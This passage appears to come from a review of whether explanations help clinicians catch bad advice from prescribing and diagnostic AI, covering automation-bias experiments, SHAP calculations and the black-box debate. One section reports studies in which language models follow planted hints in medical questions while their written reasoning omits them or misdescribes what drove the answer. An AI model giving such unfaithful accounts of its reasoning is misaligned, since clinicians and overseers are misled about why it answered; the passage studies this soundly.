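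The researchers wrote all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. At the end of each case, doctors said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. This is a better test of safety than asking whether they agreed, since a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

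The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also counts cases in which a doctor did not stop the treatment but asked for a senior or second opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would have stopped it. That is plausible, but no senior colleague took part, so 83% is the better estimate of what the doctors would have caught alone.

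Help from senior colleagues could still matter a great deal on a real ward. Doctors asked for it in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Junior doctors asked 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%. A hospital that relied on juniors to catch bad advice would need a senior colleague on call at night.

Doctors in the simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe, and doctors respond the same way. They would stop about eight of the unsafe recommendations and about 287 of the safe ones. Some of those 287 decisions would be reasonable, because a safe dose is not always the best dose. But the hospital would lose much of whatever benefit the system offered to prevent about eight serious errors.

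For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse had three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the treatment. Doctors kept to their decision 95% of the time. Two junior doctors first decided to stop an unsafe dose, then gave in and allowed it.

None of this shows what the explanations contributed. Every recommendation came with four of them:

- a statement of how much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives
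- a predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five patient variables with the most influence on the recommendation
- the three past cases with the most influence on what the system had learned

Since no doctor saw a recommendation without explanations, the 83% cannot be compared with what doctors would have stopped unaided.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for indirect evidence in the eye movements of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses had worked. They counted fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one place. If doctors were using explanations to check suspicious advice, they would probably look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

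Doctors looked at the software's screen more when its advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations on average compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers calculated afterwards that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this kind. The question is best treated as open, although Festor and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that explanations protect against unsafe advice.

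In the simulation, doctors did not return to the chart or the monitor more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so an extreme number may have looked wrong immediately, and a doctor who can already see the error has little need of an explanation. An explanation would be more useful for errors that are harder to spot, but the simulation did not include any of these.

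### Ratings of usefulness and trust

Developers often evaluate an explanation by asking clinicians whether it helped, but these experiments suggest that the answers do not reliably predict what clinicians do. In the 2023 dosing study by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and the ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

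The eye-tracking study found a similar mismatch, in that doctors' ratings of the four explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them. On a scale from 0 to 4, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations as a whole at 3.2 but the examples of past cases at only 1.4. Yet they looked at those examples about six times as much as expected from the area on the screen, the highest ratio for any of the four explanations. They may have been trying to work out what the examples meant.

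Among the clinicians choosing antidepressants, those who said they were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more useful and were more confident in their own choices, but they were less accurate and followed the advice less often. Those who called themselves "extremely familiar" chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians who rate a system more highly can therefore use its advice less. These are correlations based on self-reported familiarity, so they don't show that knowing about machine learning makes anyone prescribe badly.

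Clinicians sometimes accept bad advice even when they rightly suspect it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 21 written cases to 68 health professionals, 59 of them registered nurses. Each case came with a diagnosis and a recommendation generated by a language model, so the study tested more than treatment. Ten of the recommendations were correct and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

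On a seven-point scale, the participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones, before being told which were which. They still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected about one in six of the correct ones, although this figure counts unanswered cases as rejections. Overall, they made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation.

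That is a worrying amount of automation bias, given that the software was wrong more than half the time and participants received a correction after every case. The number should be treated with caution because the recruitment company did not verify anyone's licence, and nurses do not usually decide alone whether to accept a diagnosis. The study also did not vary the explanations, so it cannot show whether better ones would have turned lower trust into more rejections. Still, a hospital should not treat low trust ratings for bad advice as proof that staff would refuse it.

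### Explanations written by a language model

The prescribing experiments used lists, scores and short rules as explanations. Language models can write explanations in fluent sentences, and the most detailed evidence on how people respond to such explanations comes from diagnosis. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports one experiment with 623 members of the public and another with 153 primary care doctors.

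The members of the public looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or harmless. The doctors had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph from a wide range of skin diseases. Everyone saw predictions from an image-recognition model. Some saw only the prediction and its confidence level, and others also saw a heat map of the important areas, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process pictures.

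Written explanations had the strongest effect on the public, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points with a written explanation and by 8.6 points without one. Wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 points with a written explanation and by 14.6 points without. Poor written explanations of correct predictions also persuaded people, more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen similar images did.

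The language model rarely invented features, and more often described ambiguous ones as if they were clear. In one case, the image model wrongly labelled an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. This was roughly true and is a recognised warning sign, so a person without medical training could not easily tell that it did not settle the diagnosis.

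Written explanations still gave the public the best overall accuracy, because the predictions were right for ten of every twelve images. The overall change is

(share of predictions that are right × gain when right) − (share that are wrong × loss when wrong)

The net change in accuracy with written explanations is (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1), a gain of about 7.7 points, compared with about 4.7 points for the prediction alone. If the model had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points and the prediction alone by 3.0. With these figures, written explanations do better than bare predictions only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time.

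An explanation can therefore improve average accuracy without helping anyone recognise an error, by making people more likely to follow a system that is usually right. That may benefit a hospital, but it does not protect against bad advice, and the benefit disappears when the system starts to fail, which is when protection matters most.

The doctors responded differently. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that they improved by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. On average, the doctors did best with no explanation, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the difference between these two gains was not statistically significant.

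Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient because wrong predictions did not harm their accuracy. Training is a likely reason, since a doctor can compare a written explanation with what they know about the disease. The difficulty of the task probably also contributed. A doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway cannot lose accuracy by following a wrong prediction, and these doctors would have missed nearly nine in ten diagnoses. Members of the public started at about 70% accuracy on a choice between two answers, so their accuracy had much further to fall. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

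Written explanations may have helped the doctors in another way. According to Digital Health Insights, the confidence of doctors who read them better matched whether they were right, though they were not right more often. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, and an experiment that scores only the final answer does not record those steps.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) would still discourage anyone from asking a language model to give users reasons for its outputs. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, they argue that step-by-step text resembles human thought, which encourages people to treat the model as an authority and defer to it. The results for the public fit this argument better than the doctors' results do. A doctor choosing a drug could fall anywhere between these two groups, depending on how well they know the condition.

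### Why the experiments disagree

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance, and explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Only three of the 45 studies were about prescribing, while 36 were about diagnosis.

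A count like this cannot give an average effect, but it does rule out any simple claim that explanations help or harm. Differences in the advice, the clinicians and the explanations could account for much of the disagreement.

Whether explanations help probably depends mostly on whether the advice is correct. In three of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations made clinicians more likely to lose accuracy when the software was wrong. In two, they led clinicians to accept more correct advice. Both results could arise because explanations make any advice more persuasive. If so, whether a study shows a benefit would depend on how many errors its designers included. But in two other studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust in wrong advice. Persuasion alone would not do this, and the clinicians seem to have noticed a problem with the reasons.

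Whether clinicians reject bad advice also depends on how easy the error is to see. The Imperial College doctors stopped 83% of extreme doses, but Nagendran and colleagues cite a skin-diagnosis study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong advice. Anyone who gives a drug every week can recognise an extreme dose, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look plausible. Most prescribing errors probably fall between the two. The venlafaxine recommendation, for example, is wrong for a reason the clinician knows but has to remember at the time.

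Expertise has no consistent effect on how much the software helps. Nine of the studies in the review found that it helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. The results for acceptance are clearer: experts tended to trust the software less, and in two studies they were less likely to follow its wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues point out that this caution is a disadvantage when the software is right and the expert is wrong. However, a doctor who is usually right has less to gain from advice, and so loses less by rejecting it.

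Experts may also get more out of an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians were more confident when they saw explanations, but on average no more accurate than when they saw only the software's diagnosis. The most experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while inexperienced ones did better with the diagnosis alone, perhaps because they were less able to judge whether an explanation was good.

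That study gave explanations in dermatologists' own terms. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a later eye-tracking study with 76 dermatologists, did the same. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added, but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

Skin diagnosis may be an unusually favourable setting for explanations. If the software reports that a mole has an irregular border, the dermatologist can check the picture. A doctor who reads that a patient's heart rate strongly influenced a recommended dose can check the heart rate, but that doesn't show whether it justifies the dose. Most of the feature explanations in the prescribing experiments were like the heart rate example, which may be why they helped so little. No one has tested this directly by comparing reasons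 prescribers can check with reasons they can't.

In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who saw the placebo explanation, an empty sentence about diagnosis codes, did not follow the advice noticeably more than those who saw no explanation. This counts against another theory, that any explanation reassures people regardless of its content. One experiment with short cases is not conclusive, but it suggests that clinicians pay at least some attention to what an explanation contains.

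### What written cases leave out

Researchers use written cases because they give every clinician the same information, but these cases leave out much of what doctors normally use to catch errors. The clinicians in the antidepressant study could not ask the patient which side effects she feared or see her again in two weeks. In intensive care, a doctor usually gives some fluid, watches the blood pressure and adjusts. Even in the simulated ward, doctors made only one decision per patient and had no other patients waiting.

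These differences could bias the results in either direction. A doctor treating a real patient has more ways to notice that a dose is wrong and stronger reasons to care. But the doctor may also be tired, interrupted and inclined to accept the dose the software suggests. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed clinicians over time.

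The amount of bad advice was unrealistic too. A third of the recommendations were bad in both the antidepressant experiment and the simulated ward, and more than half were bad in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. Researchers need enough errors to analyze, but no hospital would keep a system that was wrong so often. Clinicians who see a bad recommendation every few cases have a reason to stay alert. After months of good advice they might check less carefully, in which case these experiments underestimate automation bias. Jacobs and colleagues prevented clinicians from learning even in the short term by telling them that each recommendation came from a different model.

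Larger samples would help show whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Suppose explanations raised the share of unsafe doses that doctors stop from 83% to 90%. By the standard formula, a study would need about 370 decisions on unsafe advice with explanations and 370 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The simulated ward produced 76, all with explanations. A written experiment could collect enough decisions, but its errors would need to be harder to spot than a massive overdose.

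A further problem is that researchers who invent the advice must also invent the explanation. Jacobs and colleagues gave bad recommendations the same kind of sensible-looking reasons as good ones. A real system might recommend the wrong drug because of a missing laboratory value or a misread diagnosis, and an accurate explanation could quickly reveal this. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how clinicians would respond to an explanation that exposed a fault. Whether real explanations expose faults depends on how the software produces them.

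## Does a displayed explanation show why the system chose the drug?

A doctor who asks a colleague "why this drug?" usually wants to know why it suits the patient better than the obvious alternative. Explanations in clinical software often cover less than that. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations in clinical decision support with users. More than 80% of them used post hoc methods, which leave the model as it is and generate an explanation afterwards. The explanation can therefore differ from the calculation that produced the advice.

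### Dividing a prediction among the patient's features

SHAP, one of the most widely used post hoc methods, is a form of feature attribution. It divides a prediction among the patient's features using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a model predicts the probability that a patient will respond to drug A, using only kidney function and age. With neither feature known, the prediction is 0.40, the average for a reference group of patients. It is 0.50 with this patient's kidney function alone, 0.44 with their age alone and 0.62 with both.

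Together the two features add 0.22, but the contribution of each depends on which comes first. If kidney function comes first, it adds 0.10 and age then adds 0.12. If age comes first, it adds 0.04 and kidney function then adds 0.18. The Shapley share of a feature is its average contribution over all possible orders:

Kidney function: (0.10 + 0.18) ÷ 2 = 0.14

Age: (0.04 + 0.12) ÷ 2 = 0.08

The shares always sum to the gap between the average prediction and this patient's prediction, here 0.22. The calculation grows quickly as features are added. The AI Clinician's 48 variables have about 280 trillion possible combinations, so software usually estimates the shares or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

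The shares account for the whole 0.22, but they don't show that the two features reinforce each other, which a doctor might want to know. Kidney function adds 0.10 by itself and 0.18 once age is known, but its share is a single figure, 0.14. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, warn that post hoc methods can hide strong interactions of this kind, which may be the reason for using a complex model. The shares also depend on the reference group. If everyone in it had the same kidney function as this patient, the share for kidney function would be zero.

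### Why one drug scored higher than another

The calculation so far explains drug A's score but not why the software preferred drug A, because that preference also depends on the alternative's score. Suppose the same model predicts the response to drug B from the same two features.

| Features known | Drug A | Drug B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Kidney function only | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
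| Age only | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| *Share of kidney function* | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| *Share of age* | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.10 |

Drug A scores 0.07 higher than drug B because of the patient's age. A screen that explained only drug A's score would list kidney function first, even though kidney function raises drug B's score slightly more and so is not a reason to prefer drug A.

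This matters if some of the data are wrong. A doctor who finds that the kidney result is another patient's might reject the advice, since kidney function topped the list. But without that result drug A still leads, by 0.44 to 0.40. The doctor has much more reason to worry if the recorded age is wrong, because without the age drug B leads by 0.57 to 0.50.

Software could show the last column without any new method, because the shares for the difference are drug A's shares minus drug B's, as long as both drugs use the same reference group. Someone still has to decide which alternative to compare, and the drug the doctor had in mind may be a more useful comparison than the one that ranked second.

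### Margins, past patients and changed inputs

An estimated advantage over the next-best option does compare treatments, but it gives the size of the preference without a clinical reason for it. It can also look much more certain than it is when shown without the number of patients behind it. Suppose the AI Clinician gives one dose a value of 70 and the next-best dose a value of 60. In the simplified example used earlier to explain these values, they meant survival rates of 85% and 80%. If the records held only 20 patients on each dose, 17 would have survived on one and 16 on the other, so the whole advantage would come from one patient.

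Some systems show similar past patients instead. Doctors often reason from earlier cases too, but software can match patients only on what the records contain. Two patients may look alike on every recorded variable and still differ in something decisive, such as a bad reaction to the drug ten years ago at another hospital. The cases also show only how patients did on the drug they received, not how they would have done on the alternative. If doctors kept drug B for the sickest patients, drug A would look better in the records even if the two worked equally well.

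A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the patient's data that would have changed the advice, for example "with normal kidney function, the software would have advised drug B". If the software finds this by rerunning the model with the new value, the statement is true of the model, and the doctor learns which drug it would have advised instead. This is especially useful to a doctor who knows that the kidney result is three days old and that the patient has since recovered.

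But many other changes, such as a slightly lower potassium level, might also have altered the recommendation, and the software has to select which to display. A counterfactual also doesn't show what would help the patient. Carriero and colleagues point out that changing an input may lower the risk a model predicts without lowering the patient's actual risk.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

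Suppose a program recommended apixaban because it came first in an alphabetical list. An explanation based on the patient's risk of stroke would be plausible but not faithful, and most doctors would find it more convincing than the true one.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four requirements for a faithful explanation in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Its steps should matter, so that reversing one could change the answer. The answer should depend on those steps and not on some unmentioned factor. The explanation should include every important cause, and its logic should be sound. The last requirement is odd, as they partly concede, because a faithful report of bad reasoning has to include its errors.

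Researchers disagree about whether a post hoc explanation can ever be faithful. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a simple stand-in for a complex model cannot match it completely. If it did, the complex model would no longer be a black box and nobody would need the stand-in. This is an argument against complete explanations, but a partial explanation can still be accurate. For example, a counterfactual found by rerunning the model is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about how the model works.

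A faithful explanation can also mislead a doctor about medicine. Carriero and colleagues showed this with 20,000 simulated hospital patients and a model that predicted kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The researchers had written the simulation, so they knew that insulin had no effect on kidney disease. Diabetes caused both the kidney disease and the insulin prescriptions, but the model had no record of diabetes. The task was diagnosis, but the problem applies equally to a model that scores drugs.

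The model predicted well, and SHAP ranked insulin as its most important feature. SHAP also linked older age to lower risk. Age raised the risk in the simulated population, but the data covered only hospital patients, among whom older people had lower risk. Both explanations described the model correctly. But a doctor who used the ranking to guide treatment might stop a patient's insulin, which would not help the kidneys and could cause serious harm.

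### Testing what language models write

Researchers can sometimes trace part of a language model's calculation and compare it with the reasons the model gives. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, but the trace showed that it had also used memorised shortcuts it didn't mention. Tracing is resource-intensive and hard to apply to large models, so researchers more often change something and see whether the reasons and the answer change too. One test plants a hint in the question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its stated reasons have left out an important cause.

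In one such experiment that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. A low rate is evidence that the stated reasons are unfaithful, though other researchers caution that the test can exaggerate the problem. Even a high rate would not prove that the reasons are faithful, because an explanation could mention the planted answer and misreport everything else.

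Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave this test to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, the latest public versions at the time. They used 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the prompt included a hint pointing to a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of cases but still chose the wrong option 80% of the time.

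Ordinary prescribing contains weaker hints than "the correct answer is B", which no hospital would write into a prompt. A doctor may type "I'm thinking of starting amoxicillin" before asking for advice, or the record may show what a colleague ordered last night. If the model only repeats that suggestion, a fluent paragraph about the likely bacteria will make its answer look like an independent second opinion. The study used only explicit hints, so it can't show how often this happens.

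In another test, each model had to quote the passages of the question that supported its reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, and the answer changed only about 10% of the time. The researchers take this as likely evidence that the reasons were unfaithful, but it is weaker evidence than the hints provide, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer. A doctor who diagnosed meningitis from a fever, a stiff neck and a rash would probably give the same diagnosis without the rash, even though the rash had influenced her.

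In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clues as well as removing them. They tested 14 models on four sets of medical multiple-choice questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model chose the same drug, and its written reasoning was still about the acute illness.

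The researchers made similar changes to severity, age, sex and whether a symptom was present. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the text mentioned the new detail only 10.5% of the time. In 72.9% of cases, the text did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. Two clinicians checked a sample of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. But the text is misleading, because a doctor reading it would assume that the model had taken the patient's actual details into account.

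The remaining cases, about 17%, are more troubling because the answer changed even though the text did not reflect the edit. The stated reasons therefore left out something that affected the answer. Two of the 11 models account for about half of these cases.

The researchers also deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning and had the models continue from there. The typical model's accuracy did not change. Most models also did not become noticeably less accurate when they had to answer without writing any reasoning. Xu, Gao and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. Calling reasoning decorative is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would also mean that it misdescribes what does drive the answer.

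The readable models were small, and the questions may have made this result unusually likely. If a model does as well without written steps, it doesn't need them for that question. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that models do rely on what they write for harder tasks, which would make the text a better guide to how they reached the answer. Calculating a dose from a child's weight and then adjusting it for poor kidney function might be such a task, but these studies did not test it.

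Decorative reasoning can still contain a good argument. If a rationale warns that the patient's potassium is already high and that spironolactone would raise it further, a doctor can check both claims without knowing how the model reached its answer. The rationale helps with this prescription, but it doesn't show what the model would recommend for the next patient with high potassium. Lack and colleagues note that some products hide the full reasoning and display a summary, sometimes from a smaller model, so the doctor may not be reading the model's own text.

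### False reassurance

Critics had raised similar objections to older kinds of explanation. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current methods were unlikely to deliver the promised trust, transparency and protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They accepted that explanations can help people study how a model behaves across many patients. But a doctor looking at the explanation for one patient often cannot tell whether it makes sense, and has to rely on intuition.

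The explanation often comes from a second, simpler model, which developers have fitted to the predictions of the model that recommends the drug instead of to patient data. The second model only approximates the first, so a doctor may come away with a false sense of understanding the first, which *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) calls "ersatz understanding". A tiny change in the patient's data can also produce a very different explanation. After an error, an investigator who trusts the approximation may look for the cause in the wrong place.

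Researchers can be falsely reassured too. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers about step-by-step reasoning in language models. Of the 35 on medicine, 14 relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model had computed, so their main claims would fail if that account were inaccurate.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept many of these criticisms but don't think they justify giving up on explanations. They reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that the objection applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, no one knows whether the model detected the kidney or something else in the same place. But each item in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that body mass index and glucose influenced a prediction may be able to judge whether the prediction is sensible.

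Research on images supports the first half of this reply, though it concerns diagnosis. Seven heat-map methods did worse than human experts at identifying signs of disease on X-rays, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. This doesn't settle whether the maps misrepresented the model, because a map that misses a tumour may correctly show that the model relied on the wrong part of the picture.

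The simulation by Carriero and colleagues is a reason to doubt the second half of the reply. Every item had a clear meaning, yet a doctor who judged the model by its explanation could easily have misjudged it. The doctor might have dismissed the link between older age and lower risk as a mistake, though it was accurate for the hospital patients in the data, or accepted insulin as medically relevant, though it had no effect on the disease.

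Cinà and colleagues also argue that people misuse explanations much as researchers misuse p-values, and that the remedy in both cases is training. But p-values remain widely misunderstood after decades of teaching, which weakens their case for training. They are more persuasive about developers, who can use explanations to discard an implausible model before testing it on patients. Developers have time to examine thousands of predictions, unlike a doctor who has to act on a single one during a ward round.

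Babic and colleagues would rather let users try out changes themselves. Their example is a decision aid for parents and doctors facing an extremely premature birth, which shows how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. For a drug recommendation, the doctor could enter a different kidney result and see whether the advice changes. Because the doctor chooses the counterfactual, the software can't pick an irrelevant one. Babic and colleagues also want regulators to put more weight on clinical trials than on explanations.

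### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, instead of black boxes with explanations added later. Such a model might be a short points score or a decision tree. Its explanation is the calculation itself, as with MYCIN's rules.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and the two-drug example shows how that can happen. Suppose a points score for drug A starts at 0.40 and adds 0.10 for this patient's kidney function and 0.04 for their age. The total is 0.54, just below drug B's 0.55, so the score would recommend drug B because it leaves out the extra 0.08 that comes from the combination. The developers could add a third line worth 0.08 for patients with both features, and a doctor could still read the score. But if hundreds of such combinations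 matter, adding a line for each would make the score too long for a doctor to read.

A readable model loses more accuracy on some kinds of data than on others. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods while remaining as readable as the scores doctors already use. Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may have little advantage when the data are structured and the features meaningful, but they expect readable models to lose more accuracy on images and genetic sequences. Prescribing models that work from age, laboratory results and current drugs are closer to the structured case, so their developers should at least try a readable model before settling for a black box.

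The model behind the INSPIRE pneumonia prompts was fairly open to inspection, because its repeated splits form a tree that a person can in principle follow. But it used more than 50 variables, so few doctors would want to read more than the branch that applies to their patient.

A readable model may be worth using even if it is less accurate. Babic and colleagues give the example of a system that allocates scarce dialysis machines among patients, where fairness requires clear rules in advance. But they would accept a black box for diagnosing abnormal heart rhythms if it performed better.

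Language models whose workings people can read are much further off. Barez and colleagues describe experiments with models that have far fewer internal connections, which makes their workings easier to trace. Such a model would have to be much larger to match the abilities of an ordinary language model, which is currently impractical.

Making a model readable does not turn its correlations into causes. Carriero and colleagues stress that their warning also applies to transparent models, because these learn from the same records. A simple points score trained on their simulated patients could also have given its highest points for insulin. Anyone could read the whole score, but to spot the problem they would have to notice that it left out diabetes.

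## Is an explanation needed if the system has been shown to work?

A hospital could ask only whether patients do better when doctors use the software, and ignore whether its explanations are faithful or misleading. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether that would be enough and found no consensus or trend over time. They name the philosophers Alex John London and Luciano Floridi as figureheads of the debate. London puts accuracy above explanation, while Floridi wants explicability to join existing principles of medical ethics such as autonomy and justice.

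### Treatments that no one can explain

Doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century without knowing for certain why it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Evidence that patients benefited was enough, and it's hard to see why software should have to meet a stricter standard than a drug.

Treatments backed by good explanations have also harmed people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed the theory was false. Researchers expected beta-carotene to help prevent lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because high-risk participants who took it with vitamin A developed more lung cancer than the control group, and more of them died. About nine in ten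 drugs that enter development never win approval, although someone had a reason to think each would work.

Doctors' judgement can be just as opaque. A specialist who lowers a dose for a frail patient may be drawing on hundreds of earlier patients, and the reason she gives afterwards may not be what influenced her. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods despite robust evidence for them.

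Insisting on reasons can therefore lead to worse treatment for some patients. Suppose a black box picks the better of two drugs for 90 of every 100 patients, and an interpretable model does so for 86. If doctors always follow the advice, a hospital that chooses the interpretable model gives four more patients in every 100 the worse drug.

But doctors don't always follow it. Suppose they are right 70% of the time when they decide alone, and that they follow the black box for half of their patients and the readable model for three-quarters. If they follow good and bad advice equally often, the results are:

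Black box: (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 70) = 80 patients in 100 on the better drug

Readable model: (0.75 × 86) + (0.25 × 70) = 82 patients in 100 on the better drug

The less accurate model now does better. This holds only if doctors follow advice more often when they are given reasons, and the dosing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues found no such effect. The example is still a good reason to test what happens to patients as well as how accurate the software is.

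The comparison with lithium also has a weakness, because a doctor may not know how lithium works but does know why she is prescribing it to this patient. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen points out that she could decide against it if, say, the trials had included hardly anyone of the patient's age. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she could make the same check on a black box by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. Their answer is reasonable if the maker publishes those details, though age and ethnicity are only a small part of what makes a patient unusual.

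A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, while software depends on local data. The same review cites a diagnostic system for eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen think explanations would not fix this kind of problem, since advice can come with sensible reasons and still be wrong. Testing the system in the hospital that wants to use it would be more useful.

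### Good reason to believe, but not yet to act

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a philosophical argument for judging a system by its results. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, they argue, if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one follows the calculation.

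Four kinds of evidence can show that the process is reliable. Developers can compare its results with known solutions and experimental data. They can also check whether the results depend on an arbitrary feature of the model. The third kind is the record of earlier successes and failures, and the fourth is expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma think insight into how the system works can add to this evidence but can't replace it. If a second program explains the first, someone still has to show that the second program is right.

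Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability justifies believing a result but is not sufficient to justify acting on it. Suppose a system correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately because waiting could be dangerous. Another waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both doctors accept the prediction and put safety first, so greater accuracy would not settle their disagreement.

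Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". One reason for concern is that a reliable system is right only "most of the time". A chemotherapy system that gets 98% of doses right is reliable by ordinary standards, but a nurse giving a dose needs to know whether it is one of the other 2%.

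### Disagreeing with a black box

Two doctors who disagree about a drug can ask each other what they have noticed, but a doctor who disagrees with software that gives no reasons can only keep her choice or give it up. A confidence score doesn't help much, because software is often overconfident and a score of 80% may not mean the same thing as a doctor saying she is 80% sure.

Suppose there are two possible drugs, the software picks the better one 90% of the time, the doctor does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, they would be likely to divide like this:

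| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software right** | 72 | 18 |
| **Software wrong** | 8 | 2 |

The doctor and the software disagree in 26 cases, and the software is right in 18 of them. If the doctor knows only their two success rates, she should defer to the software every time, which gets 90 cases right. But she would give up a correct choice in the other eight disagreements. If reasons let her recognise those eight, she would get 98 right.

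This is the best practical argument for giving reasons, because it shows that even a doctor who is worse than the software can improve on it. But it shows only that reasons could help. In the experiments on prescribing, explanations did little to help clinicians identify the bad advice. The eight cases therefore justify giving reasons that a doctor can check against the patient, not just any explanation.

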